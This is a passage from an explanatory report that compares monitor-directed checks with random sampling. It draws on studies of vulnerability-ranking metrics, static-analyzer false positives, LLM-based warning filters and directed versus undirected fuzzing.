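The only stable outcome is for both the agency and the claimants to be unpredictable. If the agency always checks, claimants are honest and the checks are wasted, but if it never checks, claimants cheat and it should start checking. When the agency checks a share p of claims, cheating earns 2(1 − p) − 8p on average, which is zero when p is 20%. When 10% of claimants cheat, the agency loses 1 on average whether it checks or not.

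The agency does better if it can publicly commit to checking slightly more than 20% of claims, chosen at random so that nobody can predict which ones. Honesty is then the best choice for every claimant, and the agency loses only about 0.2 per claim.

If the agency checks only flagged claims and claimants know how to avoid a warning, they can gain 2 by cheating without risk. To deter them, the agency must check unflagged claims at a rate above g/(g + L), where g is the gain from undetected cheating (2 here) and L is the loss when caught. If a check detects cheating only half the time, the rate must be twice as high.

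A small number of random checks deters cheating only if the penalty is severe. If the agency checks 100 of 9,445 unflagged claims, each has a 1.06% chance of being checked, so a claimant who is caught would have to lose more than 93 times the gain from cheating. At the penalty in the table, the agency would need about 1,900 random checks.

### How large the share should be

Without deterrence, setting aside a share of reviews for random samples is worthwhile only if the results could change what the team does. In the code example, seven weeks of 100 random reviews meant finding about 73 fewer bugs. If the results led to a monitor that flagged 10 of the 40 bugs the old one missed, with no additional false alarms, the team's 500 weekly reviews of flagged changes would find about 62 bugs instead of 54. The team would then make up the loss in a little over nine weeks. If the kind of code changes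 every month, it may never do so. Three missed bugs may also be too few to show how to improve the monitor.

To decide what share of its checks to give to random samples, a team needs to regularly measure the proportion of unflagged items that are faulty. It can use that proportion to estimate how much it could gain from a better monitor, and the proportion's rate of change to judge how soon an old result becomes useless. A team could start by giving random samples a fifth of its checks, then reduce that share if the proportion stays low and steady. It should also record how often a fault found by random sampling leads to a change in the monitor, and how many more faults the changed monitor catches.

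A more direct test would be to have similar teams make different shares of their checks at random, then count the bugs that users later report. These would include some that both the warnings and the random checks had missed.

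## How far real warnings beat chance, and what a second filter adds

The error rates we chose for the monitor in the code example give it a lift of 10.8. The lift of real monitors is harder to determine because most tests report how many warnings were right but not how many faults random picks would have found.

Weissberg and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on directed fuzzing and found that 11 took their targets from elsewhere, such as earlier papers or known crashes. Such tests measure how well a fuzzer reaches a good target, but a team with new code has to find the target first. Weissberg and colleagues therefore tested the methods for choosing targets, including a random pick, without running a fuzzer.

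### Code metrics, analyzers and random order

The study started with 1,621 reproducible crashes that Google's fuzzing service had found in 97 C and C++ projects. Each crash came with a stack trace, which lists the functions active when the program crashed, most often about seven. Each method ranked all of the program's functions by how suspicious they looked, and a good method puts functions from the trace near the top.

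The ranking score is higher when functions from the trace appear earlier in the ranking. Each one adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points at rank i, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by a perfect ranking's total gives a score between 0 and 1.

A trace doesn't show which of its functions contains the bug, so Weissberg and colleagues scored every ranking in two ways. Optimistic matching counts only the highest-ranked function from the trace, so a method gets a full score for putting any one of them first. Pessimistic matching treats every function in the trace as a target. If a method's top three include just one function from the trace, in third place, its optimistic score is 0.5. Its pessimistic score is 0.23, because the 0.5 is divided by the 2.13 points a perfect top three would earn.

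The table compares the methods when each could flag 25 functions or more. Every method scored significantly higher than those in the groups below it.

| Group | Method | What puts a function high on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leopard-V | Many parameters, pointer operations and nested conditions |
| 1 | Leopard-C | Many branches and loops |
| 2 | Sanitizer checks | Many places where the compiler adds a run-time check for errors |
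| 2 | CodeT5+ | A language model trained on vulnerable code predicts a flaw |
| 2 | ReVeal | A neural network that reads code as a graph predicts a flaw |
| 2 | Recent changes | Somebody changed the function recently |
| 3 | Rats and Cppcheck | A static analyzer reports a problem |
| 4 | LineVul | Another language model predicts a flaw |
| 4 | Random order | Chance |

The best method was Leopard-V, which simply adds up eleven counts. Its first choice was in the stack trace for 13% of the crashes, so it was wrong 87% of the time. That is still far better than chance. If a program has 200 functions and seven are in the trace, a random pick is right 3.5% of the time, and Leopard-V's lift is about 3.7. With 2,000 functions, the lift would be about 37. (The program sizes are invented, and being in the trace isn't the same as containing the bug.)

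Some of Leopard-V's advantage probably comes from function size, because long functions have more pointers and conditions to count. The advantage would therefore shrink if the budget were measured in lines of code.

Weissberg and colleagues call CodeT5+ almost as good as the simple metrics, but they found no significant difference between it and ranking by recent changes. With 220 million parameters, it is small by today's standards, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

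When the methods could name fewer than five functions, ranking by recency did significantly worse than CodeT5+ and ReVeal, even though an earlier study had found that recent changes introduce four out of five of the bugs that Google's service detects. Recency has high sensitivity, but its lift is low at the top of the list because most recently changed code has no bug.

Static analyzers beat random order, but by less than their reputation suggests. An earlier evaluation on the Firefox browser reported that Cppcheck found 83.5% of the vulnerabilities with 7.2% false positives. But across 97 projects, counting loops and branches was a better guide to vulnerabilities than the analyzers were.

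A monitor's average lift can also hide large differences between kinds of bug. Leopard-V was good at finding heap buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of memory it has requested while running, but it hardly ever found stack buffer overflows, where the memory belongs to a function's local variables. Because all the crashes came from fuzzers, the test can't show how any of the methods would do on logic errors that don't crash a program.

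### Bugs that no tool reported

Hassler and colleagues ran five static analyzers and 13 fuzzers on seven open-source programs containing 112 known vulnerabilities that a benchmark's makers had reintroduced. Each fuzzer got ten 48-hour runs.

They first matched reports to vulnerabilities automatically. A static analyzer got credit if it reported the right type of flaw, or one of up to 27 related types, in the right function. By this count, fuzzers found 43 of the vulnerabilities and static analyzers 40, with only 10 in common, and no tool found the other 39.

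Then two researchers read the reports to see whether a code reviewer could have identified the bug from them, which was true for only 12 of the static analyzers' 40 finds. All the tools together therefore found at most 55 of the 112 vulnerabilities, less than half. The automatic count had overstated the analyzers' success by a factor of 3.3, which is a reason to ask how the researchers behind any published figure decided which warnings were right.

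The analyzers produced more than 44,000 reports. Of the reports from CodeQL, which found the most vulnerabilities, 0.24% matched a known vulnerability. Its true precision may be higher, because some of its other reports may describe real but unknown bugs. The researchers read only the 424 reports about functions the benchmark's makers had changed to reintroduce vulnerabilities. Of those, 35 (8%) described the vulnerability.

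With a monitor like CodeQL, nearly all the cost is in following up the warnings. Each researcher spent about 20 hours on the 424 reports. At that pace, reading all 44,000 would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year's work, even with the researchers' advantage of knowing which bug to look for. CodeQL used less than half a cent of electricity for every bug it found by the automatic count.

### Small budgets and benchmark base rates

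A team with 44,000 reports and time to read 400 relies on the monitor's ranking to choose which ones to read. If thousands of reports share the top score, the team has to choose among them at random, and its expected lift is the average lift of that group. How well the monitor ranks the other reports doesn't matter, because the team won't read any of them.

In the code example, a team that can review only 45 changes would find about 5 bugs by picking at random from all 555 flagged changes. We assumed earlier that the monitor could separate 45 strong warnings, 30 of them right, from the weak ones. By reviewing the changes with strong warnings, the team would find 30 bugs, even though the monitor flags the same 555 changes.

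An analyzer's precision in tests can also differ from its precision on a team's own code. In *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs*, Akilesh, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) ran an analyzer called Rudra on about 20,000 packages written in the programming language Rust. They found that 74% of its 4,879 warnings were false, compared with 50% in earlier work.

Test sets of code warnings, like those for AI-agent monitors, can contain a larger share of real faults than occurs in practice. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 warnings that an in-house analyzer had raised about advertising software at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Of these, 105 (24%) were real. But Du and colleagues had left out many false warnings because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. Counting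 those, more than 90% of the analyzer's warnings were false.

They used the 433 warnings to test whether language models could tell real warnings from false ones. With a plain prompt, four models reached 26–29% precision, hardly better than picking warnings at random. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which a program would reach the suspect line, then has the model work out whether those conditions can all hold together. It reached 83–93% precision but discarded 12–25% of the real bugs.

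The next table applies the error rates from this test to other shares of real warnings. The error rates are rounded, so the precision in the 24% row can differ from the published figure by a percentage point.

| Share of warnings that are real | Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 94% | 97% |
| 24% (the test set) | 26% | 82% | 92% |
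| 10% | 11% | 62% | 81% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 13% | 27% |

On a balanced benchmark, where half of the warnings are real, the two LLM4PFA columns look almost equally good. If 1% are real, one has twice the precision of the other, because it keeps 2% of the false warnings instead of 6%. If 10% are real, which is closer to Tencent's experience, both are still very useful. Du and colleagues left out the warnings with missing code, which are probably harder to judge, so both may do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

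Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative. LineVul, which did no better than random order in the test by Weissberg and colleagues, was 76% accurate at Tencent because it labelled every warning false, and 76% of them were.

### Adding a cheaper second check

LLM4PFA is a filter in a cascade, a second check that uses few resources and screens the monitor's warnings before they reach the reviewers. If the filter keeps a share k of the real warnings and a share h of the false ones, it multiplies the odds that a remaining warning is real by k/h and the cascade's sensitivity by k.

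Suppose a filter in the code example keeps 90% of the 60 real warnings and 20% of the 495 false ones. That leaves 54 real and 99 false warnings, so precision rises from 10.8% to 35%, while sensitivity falls from 60% to 54%. A team with time for 100 reviews would find about 35 bugs instead of about 11. A team with time for 555 reviews would do better without the filter. It would find all 60 flagged bugs by reading every warning, but only about 56 if it skipped the warnings the filter rejected and spent the spare reviews on unflagged changes.

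A much-cited gain of this kind comes from BugLens. Li and Pei (2025) tested it in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* on warnings about drivers in Android's version of the Linux kernel. An analyzer called Suture had raised the warnings by tracing user-controlled values to places where they might do damage. BugLens first has a language model ignore any safeguards in the code and consider what could happen if an attacker set the value freely. If the result could be harmful, the model then checks whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

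Only 24 of Suture's 251 warnings were real. BugLens, using OpenAI's o3-mini model at about 10 cents per warning, kept all 24 and only 9 of the 227 false ones, raising precision from 0.10 to 0.72. It kept four real bugs that human reviewers had dismissed.

BugLens will probably do worse elsewhere. Li and Pei focused on o3-mini because it did best at this task. On a subset with 22 real bugs, o3-mini lost none, but five other models each lost between 1 and 13. Li and Pei also wrote the guidance in BugLens's prompts after seeing what kinds of bugs it had missed, and without that guidance o3-mini lost 10 of the 22.

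The count of real bugs is also incomplete in a way that favors BugLens. Li and Pei found the four extra bugs by looking closely at the warnings BugLens had kept. A real bug that both people and BugLens had rejected would still count as a false alarm. At least one such bug existed, in a driver described by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. The driver rejects any value above 16 and then copies the accepted value into a smaller number format. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check, becomes 17 when copied, and makes the driver write past the end of a 16-entry array. Someone who reads only the check and the line after it will conclude that the code is safe.

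### Filters that discard real bugs

Li and colleagues think a language model shouldn't decide which warnings to discard, because dismissing a warning means claiming that no run of the program can trigger the error. In their system, Evident, the model writes a small program that recreates the surroundings of the suspect code. A conventional analyzer then tries to prove that the error can't occur there. Evident also checks that the model hasn't excluded dangerous inputs. It keeps the warning if the proof or any check fails.

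They compared Evident with BugLens and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 200 kernel warnings, 40 of them real. The table gives their results with GPT-5.5. The last two columns are calculated from these results, assuming that reviewers read the remaining warnings in random order and never see the discarded ones.

| Filter | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | Precision afterwards | Bugs found in 50 reviews | Bugs found in 100 reviews |
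|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% | 10 | 20 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% | 19 | 22 |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 44% | 22 | 29 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% | 22 | 26 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 41% | 20 | 40 |

A team that can do only 50 reviews finds slightly more bugs with BugLens than with Evident, even though BugLens discards 14 real ones, because the team would not have reached most of those anyway. A team that can do 100 reviews has only 59 warnings to read with BugLens, so it misses discarded bugs that it had time to find.

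If reviewers will have time to read any of the rejected warnings, teams can recover part of this loss by moving those warnings to the end of the queue instead of deleting them. With 100 reviews, they would then find about 30 bugs instead of 26 using BugLens, and about 32 instead of 29 using the more cautious version of Codex.

BugLens's 14 lost bugs are consistent with its clean record in 2025 because the two results come from different versions of the filter and different definitions of a bug. Li and colleagues counted any error that can occur, whether or not it threatens security, so they switched off BugLens's security-impact check.

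Evident lost none of the 40 bugs, but by the rule of three its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The result is also less certain because Li and colleagues developed Evident's checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different language model. Evident kept all 40 bugs with each of the four models they tested, but with the weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, it discarded only 78 false alarms instead of 102.

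### Where the gains come from

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of such filters measure only the end result, without separating how a language model treats correct and incorrect evidence from an analyzer. A filter could do well by reasoning about the code or by learning when to defer to the analyzer. The paper also cites research showing that classifiers trained on old warnings owed some of their apparent success to data leakage, where information about the test answers reaches a model during training. Such leakage wouldn't help with a team's new code.

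Li and colleagues removed parts of their system, Evident, to see what each contributed. When they let the model choose the input values for the small program and left out the checks, Evident discarded 116 false alarms instead of 102, but it also discarded 9 real bugs. In eight of those cases, the model had assumed too narrow a range of inputs. Evident discarded some of the extra false alarms because of the same kind of assumption, which happened to be harmless there.

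In another variant, GPT-5.5 saw the conventional analyzer's results and made the final decision. It mostly followed the analyzer, but where it didn't, it discarded four real bugs. Overall, it removed slightly fewer false alarms than the analyzer alone. In this experiment at least, the language model helped prepare the analysis but did not improve the final decisions.

### Filters that run the program

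Akilesh and colleagues trained a filter that uses features of the Rust code around a warning to classify the warning as real or false. Fuzzing every warning would take too much computing time, so the filter runs a fuzzer on the code when its confidence is low. The training rewards good decisions, so the filter learns when fuzzing is worth the time.

In the reported results, the filter raised precision from 25.6% to 59.0% and kept 74.6% of the real bugs. The option to run a fuzzer added 10.7 percentage points to accuracy. A crash is strong evidence that a warning is right, but a run without a crash is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, especially for bugs that appear only when several threads interact in a certain order.

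The reported figures don't fit together well, though. If 25.6% of the tested warnings were real, a filter with this precision and sensitivity would be right about 80% of the time, but the reported accuracy is 65.2%. With the same precision and sensitivity, that accuracy would fit a test set in which about 45% of warnings were real. At the actual share of 25.6%, such a filter would have a precision of only about 38%. The mismatch may have another explanation, such as some of the measures being calculated separately for real and false warnings and then averaged.

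The labels are also uncertain. One reviewer labeled all 4,879 warnings, and a second reviewer, who independently labeled 150 of them, agreed with the first on 83%. With this much disagreement, some of the filter's apparent errors may be labeling errors, and a small gain in precision means little.

### Running the same filter again

A language model can give different answers when it judges the same warning twice. Li and Pei report that BugLens discarded some real bugs in single runs, but none when they took the most common answer over several runs. Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues also ran their filters three times per warning and used the majority answer. A single run of such a filter may therefore not reproduce the published results.

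How much a vote helps depends on how often a single run goes wrong. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

| Chance that one run discards a warning | Chance that at least two of three runs do | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |

A majority vote of three runs halves the chance of losing a bug that the model discards one time in five. Voting doesn't help with a bug that the model discards half the time, and it makes losing a bug more likely if the model usually discards it. A team that is more worried about losing bugs could discard a warning only when all three runs discard it. The team would then lose almost none of the bugs that a single run discards one time in five, but it would also keep about half of the false alarms that a single run discards 80% of the time.

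Repeating the filter multiplies its cost. With GPT-5.5, Evident costs about $0.50 per attempt, so three attempts at each of 200 warnings cost about $300. Suppose the team has $1,500 in total and each review costs $15 (15 minutes at $60 an hour). Without a filter, it can afford 100 reviews, which find 20 bugs. With three runs per warning, it can afford 80 reviews, which find about 33. With one run, it can afford 93 reviews, which would find about 38 bugs if a single run were just as accurate. Repetition is therefore worth the money here only if a single run's lower accuracy would make the team miss at least five of those 38 bugs.

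### Measuring lift where it matters

Weissberg and colleagues compared their methods with random order on real projects, but didn't measure how much work it takes a person to follow up a suspicion. Du and colleagues interviewed five Tencent employees and report that people spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, while a language model takes at most two minutes and costs at most 12 cents. But their data, like those used to test BugLens and Evident, contain only warnings, so they can show how much a filter improves on an analyzer, but not how much either improves on picking code at random.

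A team could measure this on its own code. It would take changes as they arrive, without adding known bugs, and draw one random sample from all changes and another from the flagged ones. Reviewers would check both samples without knowing which one each change came from. The team would then compare the bugs found per dollar in each sample, counting the cost of reviewers' recorded time and, for the flagged sample, the cost of running the monitor and any filter.

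With the figures from the code example, 1,000 random reviews would find about 10 bugs, and 200 reviews of flagged changes would find about 22. The lift would then be between 5 and 23 with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but even a lift of 5 would make directed checks the better choice if they take twice as much effort as undirected ones. At 15 minutes per review, the measurement would take 300 hours. Most of that time goes into the random sample, which the team could reuse to test other monitors on the same changes.

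## What it costs to direct the check: evidence from automated software testing

Most tests measure only the combined effect of a warning's value and the effort of following it. Software testers can separate the two with fuzzers, which try to make programs fail on generated inputs. Researchers give a directed fuzzer the exact line of a known bug, and it steers its inputs toward that line. An undirected fuzzer tests the same program without the hint. If the undirected fuzzer still finds the bug sooner, false alarms can't be the reason, because the only warning was correct.

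Most undirected fuzzers track code coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and later makes variants of it. Such a fuzzer is undirected only in that it ignores the warnings, so it is a stronger baseline than the random tester in Böhme and Paul's model, which draws inputs blindly.

### Steering a fuzzer

*LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways of directing a fuzzer. Suppose a program reads a number and runs a suspect line only if the number is greater than 42.

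A distance-based fuzzer calculates in advance how many steps separate each part of the program from the suspect line. During testing it records how close each input came and makes more variants of the closest ones. A pruning-based fuzzer stops a run as soon as it enters code that can't lead to the suspect line, in this case when the number is 42 or less. A mutation-based fuzzer uses the inputs that got through to determine that the number must exceed 42, and from then on mostly generates larger numbers.

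Distance can be a poor guide to how hard a line of code is to reach. A line two steps away, behind a check that only one input in four billion passes, can be harder to reach than a line ten steps away behind ten easy checks. *AFLGopher* (2025) attributes much of the inefficiency of directed fuzzing to distance measures that ignore how feasible each step is. Using a measure that accounts for feasibility, it reports significantly shorter times than earlier directed fuzzers. To show that directing a fuzzer is worthwhile, *AFLGopher* would also have to outperform a good undirected fuzzer.

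### Why early results favored direction

Böhme and colleagues introduced the first directed fuzzer of this type, AFLGo, in 2017. It is distance-based, gradually shifting effort toward the inputs closest to the target. They reported that it outperformed undirected fuzzing. Over the following years, other researchers published about a dozen successors and reported further gains for most of them.

Undirected fuzzers improved separately over the same period. AFLGo was a modified version of AFL, an undirected fuzzer from 2013, and most later directed fuzzers were built on one of these two, so they lacked several techniques that are now standard in undirected fuzzing. One such technique is to copy a value into the input when the program compares part of the input with that value. This gets the fuzzer past many checks that a directed fuzzer would otherwise spend a long time on.

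An old, slow base fuzzer also makes the time spent directing it look small. Suppose directing adds 100 microseconds to each run. A fuzzer that otherwise takes 1,000 microseconds per run loses about 9% of its speed, while a modern one that takes 100 microseconds loses half. Geretto and colleagues call gains that appear only on an outdated base fuzzer "imaginary".

In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers on directed fuzzing and found other problems. They also ran five directed fuzzers on 12 bugs, using 30 years of processor time, to see how much an evaluator's choices affect the results. Four of the five researchers had developed a directed fuzzer, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to the field.

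Many papers identified the target bug only by its number in a public vulnerability database, which often doesn't specify a line of code, so another team might aim the same fuzzer somewhere else. A fuzzer may also produce hundreds of crashes, and someone has to decide which of them came from the target bug. Kim and colleagues found that a small change in the rule for deciding this could substantially alter a fuzzer's measured speed, yet only 5 of the 14 papers described the step well enough for others to repeat it.

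Many papers also left out the time a directed fuzzer needs to analyze the program before testing starts, which can be longer than the testing itself. Researchers often ran each fuzzer too few times. Some papers used only three or five runs per bug, even though luck plays a large part in fuzzing.

The last problem is how to average runs that never find the bug. Suppose a fuzzer finds a bug after one hour in 10 of 16 runs, and the other six reach the 24-hour limit. Averaging only the successes gives one hour. Counting each failure as 24 hours gives 9.6 hours, and if those six runs also failed under a 48-hour limit, the average would rise to 18.6. The real average depends on how long the failed runs would have taken, which is unknown. The median is one hour regardless, because more than half of the runs had found the bug by then.

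Some of the papers that Geretto and colleagues reviewed avoided the problem by dropping every bug that at least one run failed to find. That mostly removes hard bugs and large programs. Both teams recommend survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the share of runs in which the bug remains undiscovered after each hour. It also uses the failed runs, which show that the bug went undiscovered for at least 24 hours.

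### Direction on a modern fuzzer

Geretto and colleagues then tested directed fuzzing without these faults. They rebuilt three distance-based methods on LibAFL, a fast undirected fuzzer, so that the fuzzers differed only in how they used the target. LibAFLGo uses AFLGo's original method. LibHawkeye adds a pointer analysis, which works out which functions the program might call when it chooses one at run time. LibDAFL measures distance along the flow of data instead of the order of execution. They also ran Beacon, an existing pruning-based fuzzer.

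The bugs came from Magma, a benchmark of real bugs that researchers have put back into open-source programs. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to part of the program, and a given harness can't reach many of the bugs. Geretto and colleagues started with 138 combinations of harness and bug and kept the 40 in which LibAFL reached the buggy code at least once in ten seven-day runs. They ran each fuzzer on each combination 16 times, for 24 hours per run on one processor core, and gave the directed fuzzers one correct target line per bug.

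The table shows the number of successful runs, calculated from the published success rates. A program that a fuzzer couldn't build counts as a failure. The last column covers the ten harder combinations, those where LibAFL's median time was over an hour or where it failed in more than half, but not all, of its runs.

| Fuzzer | Use of the target | Time to build one PDF program | Runs that found the bug (of 640) | Same, ten harder combinations (of 160) |
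|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibAFL | None | 1 minute | 505 | 73 |
| LibAFLGo | Distance | 1.3 minutes | 505 | 74 |
| LibHawkeye | Distance, with pointer analysis | 61 minutes | 429 | 58 |
| LibDAFL | Distance along data flow | 14 minutes | 320 | 33 |
| Beacon | Pruning | 11 hours | 143 | 2 |

LibAFLGo had the exact location of each bug but found it no more often than LibAFL, which did not have that information. The two also performed equally well on hard-to-find bugs, where direction might be expected to help most, even though that comparison is slightly biased against LibAFL because it selects combinations on which LibAFL happened to be slow.

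The two fuzzers were also close on speed. Counting build time, LibAFLGo was significantly faster on one combination and significantly slower on six. In about half of those six, both fuzzers found the bug so quickly that LibAFLGo's slightly longer build decided the result. Only two of the significant differences amounted to hours, and LibAFLGo was slower in both. Its median time was 2.5 hours compared with 25 minutes for one bug, and 8.5 hours compared with 5.3 for the other. Geretto and colleagues think its distance measure misdirected it.

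The newer methods, LibHawkeye and LibDAFL, did worse than the original, LibAFLGo. LibAFLGo significantly beat LibHawkeye on nine combinations and lost on two, and beat LibDAFL on five and lost on three. Geretto and colleagues conclude that none of the directed methods matches LibAFL across the whole benchmark.

Geretto and colleagues kept only bugs in code that LibAFL could reach within a week, which may have removed the cases where direction matters most. They argue that this selection is fair because a directed fuzzer only changes the order of exploration, so an undirected one with enough time can reach the same code. But a team warned about hard-to-reach code has limited time, and the purpose of direction is to reach that code sooner. Geretto and colleagues also had to approximate part of DAFL's method, so the original might do better than LibDAFL. They tested no mutation-based fuzzer,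 so the question remains open for that approach.

Direction sometimes helped a great deal. LibAFL found one bug in the PDF program in only half of its runs, with a median time of 20 hours. LibDAFL found it in every run, with a median time of 14 minutes, of which only about 20 seconds was fuzzing and the rest was the build. On another bug in the same program, LibHawkeye succeeded in 44% of runs, no other fuzzer succeeded in more than 12%, and LibDAFL never succeeded. A correct warning can therefore be very valuable, but nobody could have told beforehand which method would suit which bug.

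### Paying for the analysis

The largest overhead in these experiments comes before testing begins. A directed fuzzer has to analyze the whole program to calculate distances, and most have to repeat the analysis for each new target. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, LibAFL's build took 14 seconds and LibHawkeye's took about two hours. Beacon's took 35 to 40 hours when it succeeded. LibHawkeye and Beacon couldn't build PHP, a widely used programming language.

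Suppose an undirected fuzzer needs T hours to find a bug. A directed one spends A extra hours on analysis and then searches k times as fast, so it finishes first when A + T/k is less than T, or

T > A × k / (k − 1).

Directed fuzzing saved time overall on one of two bugs in the PDF program but not on the other. LibHawkeye found the first bug in 7 minutes of fuzzing, compared with LibAFL's 14, but needed an extra hour of build time. At twice LibAFL's speed, it would have saved time overall only if LibAFL had needed more than two hours. LibDAFL found the second bug in 20 seconds, while LibAFL took 20 hours. With a speedup of about 3,600 times and about 13 minutes of extra build time, LibDAFL would have saved time overall if LibAFL had needed more than about 13 minutes.

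If an undirected fuzzer would find the bug before the analysis finishes, the analysis can't save time, however much it speeds up the search that follows. LibAFL's median time was 25 minutes or less for 27 of the 40 combinations. A team could run an undirected fuzzer for the first hour and run a slow analysis only if the suspicion is still unresolved. This plan resembles the hybrid that Böhme and Paul proposed. It helps only if the directed method is good at finding the remaining bugs, and none of the methods in the table clearly is.

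A better analysis might also become fast enough. Geretto and colleagues cut build times by moving the calculations into the last stage of compilation and keeping everything in memory, so most LibAFLGo builds took about a minute. But its fast analysis gives too little useful guidance, whereas the slower ones sometimes give very good guidance too late.

### Slower runs

Directing a fuzzer can also slow the search itself. The survey *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) notes that researchers tend to measure how soon a fuzzer reaches its target and neglect the overhead. A fuzzer that runs fewer inputs per second has fewer chances to trigger the bug.

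Pruning is supposed to save execution by filtering out inputs that can't reach the target. The survey cites two systems, including Beacon, that can save over 80% of the path execution this way. Yet even without counting its build time, Beacon outperformed LibAFL on only one bug and did significantly worse on four. Beacon also ran without the memory-error detector that slowed the other fuzzers, which should have helped it.

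Modern fuzzers usually save time by keeping one process running and feeding it input after input. This works only if each run finishes properly and leaves the process clean for the next. Beacon stops runs partway through, so it has to start each one in a fresh copy of the process, which takes longer. Suppose a full run takes 100 microseconds and making a fresh copy takes 400. Cutting the run to 20 microseconds saves 80% of the execution time but raises the total from 100 to 420 microseconds. Pruning can also remove a path needed to trigger the bug, in which case the fuzzer never finds the bug.

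In the code example, the equivalent would be a rule that lets reviewers stop reading a change as soon as it looks harmless but requires them to reopen the whole project for each change. Whether this saves time depends on how long reopening takes compared with reading, so a test with unusually slow reviewers would make the rule look good.

### Losing chance discoveries

A fuzzer that concentrates on one line tests the rest of the program less. Geretto and colleagues didn't measure this effect. They activated one bug at a time to keep the others from interfering, so there were no other bugs to find. Their results therefore probably understate the advantage of undirected fuzzing for a team that wants to find as many bugs as possible.

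Their figures for libsndfile, a library that reads audio files, give a rough idea of the difference. LibAFL, which is undirected, found seven of the library's bugs in every run, with median times between one and 25 minutes. If all seven were present at once and didn't interfere with each other, a single undirected run of about half an hour would probably find most of them. LibHawkeye would have to take the targets one at a time, and its seven medians add up to 68 minutes. LibAFLGo's add up to about 165 minutes, mostly because of one bug. Both directed tools had an exact target for each bug, which no real team would have for all seven.

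Some directed fuzzers accept several targets. But Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Critical Code Guided Directed Greybox Fuzzing for Commits* that existing ones mainly try to reach a single target, so they are poorly suited to a code change that touches several places. LibAFL doesn't direct its testing toward particular lines, so it tests any number of suspect lines in the same run without extra work.

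### Bugs in recent code changes

A recent code change is a more realistic warning than an exact target line. Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, tested fuzzers on ten real bugs in ten open-source programs, selected at random from the reports of Google's fuzzing service. They gave the directed fuzzers the lines changed when each bug was introduced, without saying which line was wrong. They set time limits of five minutes and one hour, both including the build, based on what 44 practitioners had told them they would accept, and ran each fuzzer 20 times on each bug.

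Four of the bugs were not found by any fuzzer within an hour. Three others needed no new fuzzing, because an input saved from earlier testing or supplied by the developers already triggered each one. Only the remaining three could distinguish the fuzzers, and one of those was in a program that the directed fuzzers couldn't build. The table gives the results for the other two, which were in haproxy and openvswitch, programs that handle network traffic. AFLChurn concentrates on code that has changed recently or often.

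| Fuzzer | Type | haproxy build | haproxy bug found in 5 minutes | openvswitch build | openvswitch bug found in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Undirected | 84 s | 95% | 31 s | 60% |
| AFL++ | Undirected | 195 s | 25% | 70 s | 40% |
| AFLGo | Directed | 198 s | 85% | 109 s | 90% |
| SelectFuzz | Directed | 220 s | 10% | 208 s | 55% |
| AFLChurn | Recent changes | 1,168 s | 0% | 151 s | 90% |

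On haproxy, AFLChurn was still building when the five minutes ran out. On openvswitch, AFLGo found the bug in 18 of 20 runs and AFL in 12, even though AFLGo had over a minute less to fuzz. This is the experiment's best result for directed fuzzing, but a gap this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two fuzzers were equally good. Given an hour, all five fuzzers found both bugs in every run.

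Wolff and colleagues found no clear advantage for either directed fuzzers or those that follow recent changes, but with only two or three informative bugs, they could hardly have detected anything but a very large one. The study gives better evidence about build time and compatibility. SelectFuzz took ten times as long to build as AFL on average, and CIDFuzz, a fuzzer designed for code changes, could handle only two of the ten programs.

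The starting inputs made more difference than direction did. In the experiments above, every fuzzer started from inputs that two undirected fuzzers had each collected over two weeks, before the bug was introduced. When the fuzzers started instead from the test files in each program's own repository, none of them found the haproxy bug within five minutes, and AFL's success rate on openvswitch after an hour fell from 100% to 55%. The earlier undirected testing therefore helped both directed and undirected fuzzers. A team that uses all its testing effort on current warnings doesn't collect such inputs for later use.

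### Confirming a bug or finding one

Nearly all of these experiments measure how long a fuzzer takes to expose one bug at a known location. That measure suits a developer who wants to reproduce a crash report or test a particular warning. A team with a list of uncertain warnings and a fixed amount of computation wants to find as many bugs as possible, and exposing a bug quickly when the target is correct doesn't guarantee that. Wolff and colleagues come closer to the team's problem because they used imprecise targets, but they too counted only the one known bug in each program. Weissberg and colleagues measured the quality of targets but did not run a fuzzer.

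False warnings have an unusual cost here. A person who reads a false warning can often see why it is wrong and move on. A fuzzer can show that a warning is right by crashing the program, but it can't show that one is wrong, so a false warning uses up the entire time limit. Suppose the analysis takes A hours per warning, a successful search takes t hours on average, the time limit is L, and a share p of warnings is right. If the fuzzer always finds a real bug within the limit, the computation per confirmed bug is

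A/p + t + L × (1 − p)/p.

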